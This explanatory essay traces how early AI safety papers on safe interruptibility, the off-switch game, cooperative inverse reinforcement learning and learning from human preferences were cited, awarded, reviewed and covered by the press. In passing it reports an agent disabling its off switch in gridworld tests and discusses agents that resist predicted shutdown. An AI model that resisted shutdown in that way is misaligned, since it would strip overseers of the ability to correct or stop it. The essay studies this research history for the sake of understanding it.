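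## How often the papers have been cited, and by whom

The human-preferences paper is almost certainly the most cited of the four headline papers. Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers, placed it fifteenth among the most influential papers of NIPS 2017 in a *Certificate of Recognition* issued in March 2026. The conference accepted nearly 700 papers, so this puts it in the top 2 or 3 percent. The competition was strong and included "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

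A rank within one conference and year is a fairer measure than a total, since every paper ranked has had the same time to collect citations. But Paper Digest counts citations in granted patents as well as in research papers, so the rank partly measures commercial use. Many of the citations probably came after 2022, as companies adopted the method for chatbots. The 2026 rank can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how the count grew from year to year.

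The cooperative-game paper's citation count is on a different scale. One listing shows 724 citations, with no date for the count. This is enough to show that the total is in the hundreds or low thousands, but not to compare the paper with others, because databases cover different publications and their totals change every week.

Preprints make the totals harder to interpret. The computer science bibliography dblp has separate entries for the 2016 preprint of "The Off-Switch Game" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, their 2017 AAAI workshop paper, and their IJCAI paper. Wängberg and colleagues finished their analysis of the game in June 2017, two months before IJCAI, and dated the original to 2016, so they were presumably citing the preprint. A database that keeps the entries separate would not count that citation toward the IJCAI paper.

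If three papers cite the preprint, one cites the workshop paper and two cite the IJCAI version, the IJCAI paper has six citations in a database that merges the entries and two in one that doesn't. The merged count is the better measure of how much attention the idea received, but a poor measure of what main-track acceptance added, because some of the citing researchers had read the paper before any main track accepted it.

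### Awards

The large machine learning conferences give a test-of-time award to papers they published ten years earlier, so papers from 2016 became eligible in 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) chose two, including the paper known as DCGAN, by Radford, Metz and Chintala, which showed how to train a type of neural network that generates images. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026) chose "Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning", by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues.

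None of the four headline papers appeared at either conference, so they weren't competing for these awards. The ICML winner is still a useful comparison because safety researchers used it. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents with A2C, a variant of Mnih's algorithm, and an A2C agent learned to disable its off switch in the gridworld tests. Researchers in any part of reinforcement learning could use Mnih's algorithm, whatever they thought about the long-term future.

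The cooperative-game paper would be eligible for the 2026 award at NeurIPS, which did not appear to have announced its choice from 2016 by 4 December 2026. The 2025 award went to a 2015 paper, Faster R-CNN, which describes a fast way to find objects in images. By then, Faster R-CNN had more than 56,700 citations (NeurIPS, 2025), about 78 times the cooperative-game paper's 724.

Citations alone don't decide these awards, but ICLR said it looked for profound influence on machine learning as a whole. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" has mainly influenced people who work on value alignment, so it seems unlikely to win. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" becomes eligible in 2027 and has a much better chance, although it will compete with "Attention Is All You Need".

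### What people cite the papers for

People can cite a paper because they use its method, because they care about the problem it describes, or for other reasons, such as listing related work. The table sorts some of the works that have engaged with the headline papers.

| Headline paper | Mainly use or analyse the method or model | Mainly discuss the safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong | Langlois and Everitt, 2021 | *Distributional AGI Safety*, 2025; *The Law of Stop*, 2026 |
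| Cooperative game | Malik and colleagues, 2018; Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025; Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026 | *The Specification Trap*, 2025 |
| Off-switch game | Wängberg and colleagues, 2017; Garber and colleagues, 2024 | Neth, 2025 |
| Human preferences | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Wen and colleagues, 2024 |

None of these works belongs in the third category because the sample includes only works that discuss the original papers at some length. A random sample of citing papers would contain many more passing mentions, especially of the human-preferences paper, since anyone who trains a language model on human feedback has a reason to cite it in a single sentence.

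Researchers who cite the cooperative game or the off-switch game for technical reasons usually also explain its purpose, because it is hard to use either model without mentioning the problem it addresses. Malik and colleagues wanted a faster algorithm for the cooperative game, but their abstract begins with the goal of AI systems that correctly identify what their users want. Wängberg and colleagues criticised the mathematics of the off-switch game but still described it as a model of "a highly intelligent robot interacting with a human".

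The method in the human-preferences paper is much easier to separate from its motive. In October 2023, Michael Munje presented the paper by Christiano and colleagues to a robot learning class at the University of Texas at Austin. His slides start with the question of how to get robots to do what people want, "such as complex skills". They then list two older options, imitating an expert or writing a reward function by hand "and hope for the best". This is close to the paper's own opening, and the class could understand it without an opinion about superintelligence. This is only one class, but it shows how people with no interest in long-term safety can come to use a long-term safety paper.

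By contrast, some people cite the off-switch paper more for the problem than for the result. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell by a philanthropic research funder, describes an AI that disables its off switch because somebody might press it by accident and stop it from finishing its task. The profile credits the 2017 paper with proving this long-standing idea. That matches the paper's result about a robot that is certain of its objective, but the main theorem is about a robot that is uncertain of it. The profile also describes the AI as disabling the switch "over time", whereas the robot in the game makes a single decision.

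Schmidt Sciences was writing about people it supports, so the profile isn't independent evidence of the paper's reputation. Russell, another co-author, is a senior fellow of the organisation's AI2050 programme.

Much of the early follow-up work also came from the same group of researchers. Jaime Fernández Fisac worked on the faster algorithm for the cooperative game in 2018 and returned to the subject with Lazarski in 2026. Russell, Christiano, Amodei and Brown helped extend their own papers. Everitt and Hutter were among those who criticized the off-switch game's mathematics.

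Researchers in a new subject normally cite their own group's work, and these researchers weren't doing so to pad their counts. But those citations mainly show that the group kept working on the subject. Citations from outsiders, such as Neth's objections or the legal study *The Law of Stop*, are better evidence that the ideas had spread. The less-known papers have mostly reached specialists in a single technical question.

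### A field that grew around them

How often these papers were cited each year also depends on how many people were writing about safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted safety papers in the main tracks of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The conferences nearly tripled in size over that period, so if the share had stayed the same, there would have been about 100 safety papers in 2025.

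*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched a larger collection with a different method and found a similar overall share.

| | Silva | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | 10 | 12 |
| Period | 2020–2025 | 2020–2025, without NeurIPS and ICML for 2025 |
| Material | Main-track papers | Also workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials in the proceedings |
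| Papers searched | 69,290 | 102,329 |
| Sorting method | A language model put each paper in one category, based on its title and abstract | A keyword search, then a language model to remove irrelevant papers |
| Safety papers | 2,182 (3.1%) | 2,874 purely on safety (2.8%), plus 609 that mixed safety and ethics |

Both counts depend on how safety is defined. Silva defined it as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put most robustness work in a separate category. Roytburg and Miller called a paper purely about safety if it matched some of their 114 safety keywords and none of their 102 ethics keywords. Neither definition requires an author to care about the long term, so a paper on stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions could count under both.

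At least six of the roughly 1,250 papers that NIPS accepted in 2016 and 2017 had some connection with long-term safety, which is also about 0.5%. The comparison is rough, because Silva's robustness category would probably have included Steinhardt and Liang's paper, and there may have been other safety papers that nobody identified. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the share grew much between the first acceptances and 2020. More than half of the safety papers Silva found across six years are from 2025. That timing fits the spread of chatbots much better than a breakthrough in 2016.

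*AI Safety for Everyone* reports that the number of safety publications has been growing since 2016, and attributes this partly to the development and deployment of deep learning. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that papers and citations both grew faster after 2015 in every AI subfield it examined, and suggests that deep learning, more data and open datasets were the likely causes. The rise in safety papers since 2016 is therefore weak evidence that the first main-track papers caused it.

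Safety research had become far larger without becoming much more connected to the people who study present harms. Eighteen researchers wrote the four headline papers and three of the less-known ones. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had published only on safety, though most of them had just one paper in the collection. Among people with at least two papers on safety or ethics, 83% of collaborations were within the same field. About 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

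The work that filled the conferences also differs from most of the early papers. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on scores calculated by a program. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva argues that the field has defined safety too narrowly and neglected racial harm in particular. Judging by these figures, experimental papers like the one by Christiano and colleagues seem to have more natural successors today than theorems about interruption or off switches.

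Roytburg and Miller's account of the field's origins doesn't name any of the four headline papers. It goes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they credit with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda. They left preprints such as this one out of their own count because preprints don't go through peer review. They also studied co-authorship instead of citations, because they considered citations a noisy and imperfect sign of how other researchers received a work.

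Growth on this scale can make a paper look more influential than it is. If the same share of safety papers, one in twenty, cited the cooperative game every year, it would have received about 2 citations from safety papers in 2020 and 64 in 2025 at the conferences Silva studied. With only 30 in 2025, its citation count would still have risen steeply, while the share of safety papers citing it would have fallen by about half.

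## What people took the acceptances to mean

Institutes, journalists, funders and researchers left some conflicting evidence of what they thought the acceptances proved. Citation counts don't settle the question, because they measure only how much other researchers used the papers. Some took the acceptances to show that worries about far more capable AI could lead to sound technical work. A sceptic could answer that reviewers had approved only some mathematics and experiments, that famous employers and new money had made the subject respectable, or that the papers got in because they left out the hardest part of the problem.

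### Two announcements and a conference report

The interruptibility paper attracted the most public attention in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that Armstrong and Orseau would present it at UAI, which it called "one of the most prestigious" conferences in machine learning. UAI is well respected but much smaller than NIPS, and the institute was promoting its own researcher. Armstrong didn't treat the acceptance as a sign that other researchers now shared his concerns, saying in the same announcement that there was still "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community". He put this down to how new the field was.

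MIRI mentioned the conference in one sentence of its announcement, without praise, and used most of the text to explain how the result fitted into its own research. It described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one part of corrigibility, the interventions that change what an agent does. Armstrong's earlier idea, utility indifference, was an attempt to formalise another part, the interventions that change an agent's goals. MIRI said it wanted corrigible systems because, if a superintelligent system with the wrong goals lets people correct it, they can find the right goals partly by trial and error.

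Krakovna was pleased by how much safety work she saw at NIPS 2016. She grouped the papers by topic and noted only in brackets whether each came from the main conference or a workshop. Her one complaint was that most of them were about inverse reinforcement learning. A donor who published a comparison of AI-risk charities that December also paid little attention to venues. Of the five papers the donor considered the year's most valuable, two had been in the main track at UAI and three were preprints. People who already cared about the problem seem to have judged papers mostly by their content, so acceptance mattered more as a possible signal to everyone else.

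The Future of Life Institute made the largest claim. In its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the institute's president was delighted to have helped the "beneficial-AI movement go mainstream" and mentioned the scores of papers its grantees had published. Most of those papers weren't about long-term risk, so they are better evidence that the institute had funded mainstream researchers than that those researchers had accepted its concerns.

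### The big red button

Journalists began covering the interruptibility paper before it was presented. The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) is dated 8 June, and the conference opened on 25 June. Anthony Cuthbertson's Newsweek story began with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and concluded that the method could one day save the world. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* described the Future of Humanity Institute as the research institution of "A.I. doomsayer Nick Bostrom".

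Cuthbertson called the paper peer-reviewed, and so did the Business Insider story that became the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016). Neither explained what the reviewers had checked. A reader could easily have concluded that experts had endorsed a defence against superintelligence, although most of the paper is about two standard learning algorithms.

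El Mhamdi and colleagues complained that the "big red button" was a misleading description, citing Business Insider, Newsweek and Wired. This was a fair criticism of the headlines, one of which described a kill switch that could prevent "an AI uprising". But Orseau and Armstrong had used the phrase themselves in their abstract, as an illustration in which a human operator presses "the big red button" to stop a harmful sequence of actions. The press reported the button as their invention.

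Cuthbertson also described the method as a way to keep advanced machines from ignoring commands to turn off. But the theorems require the agent to ignore some stop signals during training. That is acceptable for a robot learning to sort boxes, but an emergency switch should work every time.

Orseau was less alarmist than the headlines. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over*, he told the BBC that it was "sane to be concerned" but that the state of knowledge didn't yet require anyone to worry. He told Business Insider that an agent that can predict its own shutdown will resist in order to get its reward, and that the framework makes the agent believe it has chosen to shut itself down. The second claim describes the method well, but the first goes beyond the theorems, because the results for Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover agents with foresight.

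Noel Sharkey, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, also responded to the idea of a kill switch. He thought it was important to have one, but said it would be even better if an AI program could detect that it was going wrong and stop itself. This is a reasonable wish but has little to do with whether interruptions bias what a machine learns.

### Sound technical work from a long-term worry

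Before 2016, a sceptic could say that fears about advanced AI had produced a lot of argument but little that other researchers could check. Afterwards there were definitions that others could use, test and criticise. El Mhamdi and colleagues are the best example, because they worked at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, not at the institutes that had produced the earlier work. They found that the 2016 definition didn't suit several agents learning at once, and replaced it.

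El Mhamdi and colleagues also connected safe interruptibility to their own subject, distributed computing, where a *Byzantine* participant is one that may behave as badly as possible. In their two-car example, Adam might brake maliciously to teach Bob's car behind him to drive dangerously. They pointed out that a car whose learning ignores interruptions is also protected against this. Orseau and Armstrong had been thinking about machines that resist well-meaning people, but the same property helps when people are malicious.

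*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), published at IJCAI, collected references for what they called an emerging field. Everitt and Hutter had contributed to that field themselves, so the survey is weaker evidence of outside interest than the EPFL paper.

The argument is limited because a correct theorem about interruptions shows only that one question inspired by the long-term worry has a precise answer, not that machines will ever resist shutdown. Someone who thinks they never will can still accept the whole proof.

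### What reviewers agreed to

On one view, the conferences accepted these papers as work on reinforcement learning and game theory, and did not judge the case for long-term risk. A NIPS reviewer could give a proof about cooperative games full marks while thinking that superintelligence was nonsense, and none of the published reviews mentions losing control of a machine.

*The Off-Switch Game* fits this view poorly, since Turing's warning was in its first paragraph. The literature review fits even less well, because its title is about the safety of artificial general intelligence and its abstract begins by claiming that such AI would be a major event and that it raises "serious safety concerns". But IJCAI published it in a separate survey track, where reviewers mainly judge whether a survey covers its subject well. Both cases show that reviewers would tolerate the long-term argument, though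 they may not have agreed with it.

A 2016 survey gives some idea of what such reviewers believed. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues questioned researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). About 350 replied, roughly one in five of those contacted. The survey quoted a passage from Russell's 2014 comment on machines with badly chosen goals. About 40% of respondents thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and about 30% thought the problem was unimportant or not real. But more than 60% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

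A typical reviewer may have thought that Russell had a point and that there was no hurry. That would explain why reviewers neither objected to the long-term passages nor praised them. The survey went to people who had published in 2015, before any of the headline papers appeared, so their answers are a baseline rather than a reaction to those papers. About one in five replied, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

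Later surveys found more concern. In 2023, a little over half of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important. But the samples and questions had changed. The 2022 survey went to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, as in 2016, while the 2023 survey went to authors from six publication venues and had nearly 2,800 respondents. The 2022 survey also added some questions that asked directly about human extinction. The conferences had grown several times over, so many of the later respondents had entered the field after 2016, and chatbots had become famous in the meantime. The increase can't be credited to a handful of papers, and only an identical survey of the same people could have shown whether anyone had changed their mind.

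### Names and money

A third explanation is that the subject became respectable because of the people and institutions behind it. All three headlines that El Mhamdi and colleagues cited named Google. Newsweek mentioned the paper's peer review in a single phrase but spent several paragraphs on Google, Musk and Bostrom. The money was also new. Open Philanthropy, one of the first funders of Russell's center at Berkeley, had put \$1,186,000 into the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants (Open Philanthropy, 2017), about a sixth of the total.

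The best evidence that it mattered who made the argument comes from a funder's criticism of MIRI. In 2016, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the value alignment problem early and in detail, but believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it "for fear of being associated with MIRI". If that is right, Russell could make much the same argument as MIRI and get a better hearing. Open Philanthropy gave no names or numbers as evidence, though its advisers worked in the field and were in a position to know.

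A famous employer probably did more to bring readers to an accepted paper than to get it accepted, since NIPS reviewers weren't told who had written a paper, though some could have recognised a preprint. Nor did a famous employer guarantee readers. The paper on corrupted rewards also had DeepMind co-authors and openly named the long-term danger, but it attracted little notice.

### An unofficial peer review of MIRI

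People also used expert judgement when they had no conference decision to rely on. Open Philanthropy, for example, organised its own review of MIRI's work because the work was so unusual. MIRI submitted five results from 2015 and 2016, none of them a headline paper. Only one, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, had appeared in the proceedings of a conference, on interactive theorem proving. The others were two preprints, an unfinished draft and a result that MIRI presented in person.

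Eight outside academics and four of Open Philanthropy's own advisers took part. The advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah) were well qualified, but they had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a different research programme.

The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The exception was the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which impressed the new reviewers most. Its outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. It was also the only result that had already passed peer review, though this is a single case.

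Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$500,000 instead of the \$1.5 million a year it had considered. It chose the amount partly to signal its attitude, and when it announced the grant, it explained at length what it was and wasn't endorsing. The acknowledgements in a paper don't explain what its funders endorse.

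MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, its director Nate Soares (2016) called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts had responded. MIRI (2016) accepted that many of the criticisms were reasonable, and suggested that it might have explained its results poorly or that their importance might be inherently hard to judge from the papers alone.

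The prediction came true, but that doesn't show whether the reviewers were wrong, because MIRI had expected the same response whether its work was good or bad. The result MIRI had presented in person was about *logical induction*, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. After MIRI wrote it up, one reviewer's enthusiasm for it was a large part of why Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI \$3.75 million over three years in 2017. So the funder's opinion of the research depended heavily on how complete the work was and who read it.

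### The part that didn't fit

A conference paper has to persuade strangers in a few hours, using a proof or an experiment they can check. If the most important questions about advanced AI can't yet be put in that form, a field that depends on conferences will gradually replace them with questions that can. Most of the support for this argument came from people at MIRI. MIRI's announcement described interruptibility as only one part of corrigibility, and Yudkowsky argued that the method left out the most important case, a machine that foresees its own shutdown. A year later, the donor who had ranked the 2016 papers was also wary of giving much credit to work that made present systems safer without addressing the big problems, which the donor thought probably hastened the arrival of unsafe human-level AI.

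None of them blamed the conferences for changing the problem, however. Hadfield-Menell came closest when he said, from memory, that some of his motivations for one paper couldn't have got through peer review in 2015.

"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" is the best counterexample to the idea that researchers had to make safety problems easier to get them into a conference. MIRI researchers co-wrote it, it deals with agents that reason about agents as powerful as themselves, and it contains no household robots or cars, yet UAI accepted it. Leike and his co-authors could present it as the solution to a known problem in game theory. They never mentioned AI risk or explained why the result would matter to anyone worried about AI. MIRI's other work didn't solve a problem that was already well known, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers had trouble seeing its point.

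### Evidence that could settle the argument

These explanations could all be true at once. A paper could have been sound but left out the hardest question, while reviewers approved only its mathematics and its publicity came from Google. Better evidence could still test each explanation.

| Explanation | What would test it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| The long-term worry can produce sound technical work | Whether researchers with no stake in safety confirm the results and build on them | A fair amount, including the work of El Mhamdi and colleagues and corrections by critics |
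| Reviewers approved only the technical content | The same paper reviewed with and without its passages on long-term risk, or interviews with the reviewers | Published NIPS reviews and surveys of authors in general, but no such experiment |
| Names and money made the subject respectable | How similar papers by unknown researchers fared, including rejected ones | Blind review at NIPS, and Open Philanthropy's impression of how researchers saw MIRI |
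| Fitting the venues removed the hardest part | Rejected versions, early drafts and projects that researchers gave up | Two versions of the off-switch paper and Hadfield-Menell's interview |

The experiment in the second row would be fairly cheap to run. Organisers could take a set of technically similar papers, write two introductions for each, one about household robots and one about machines that escape human control, and assign the versions to reviewers at random. NIPS had already run an experiment on its own reviewing in 2014. But the experiment could no longer show how reviewers in 2016 would have reacted, because the long-term argument is much more familiar now. Interviews with the original reviewers would have a similar problem, since they would have to remember what they thought of superintelligence before chatbots made it a common topic. The organisers may still hold the rejected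 submissions and private discussions from 2016 and 2017, which would be better evidence than anyone's memory.
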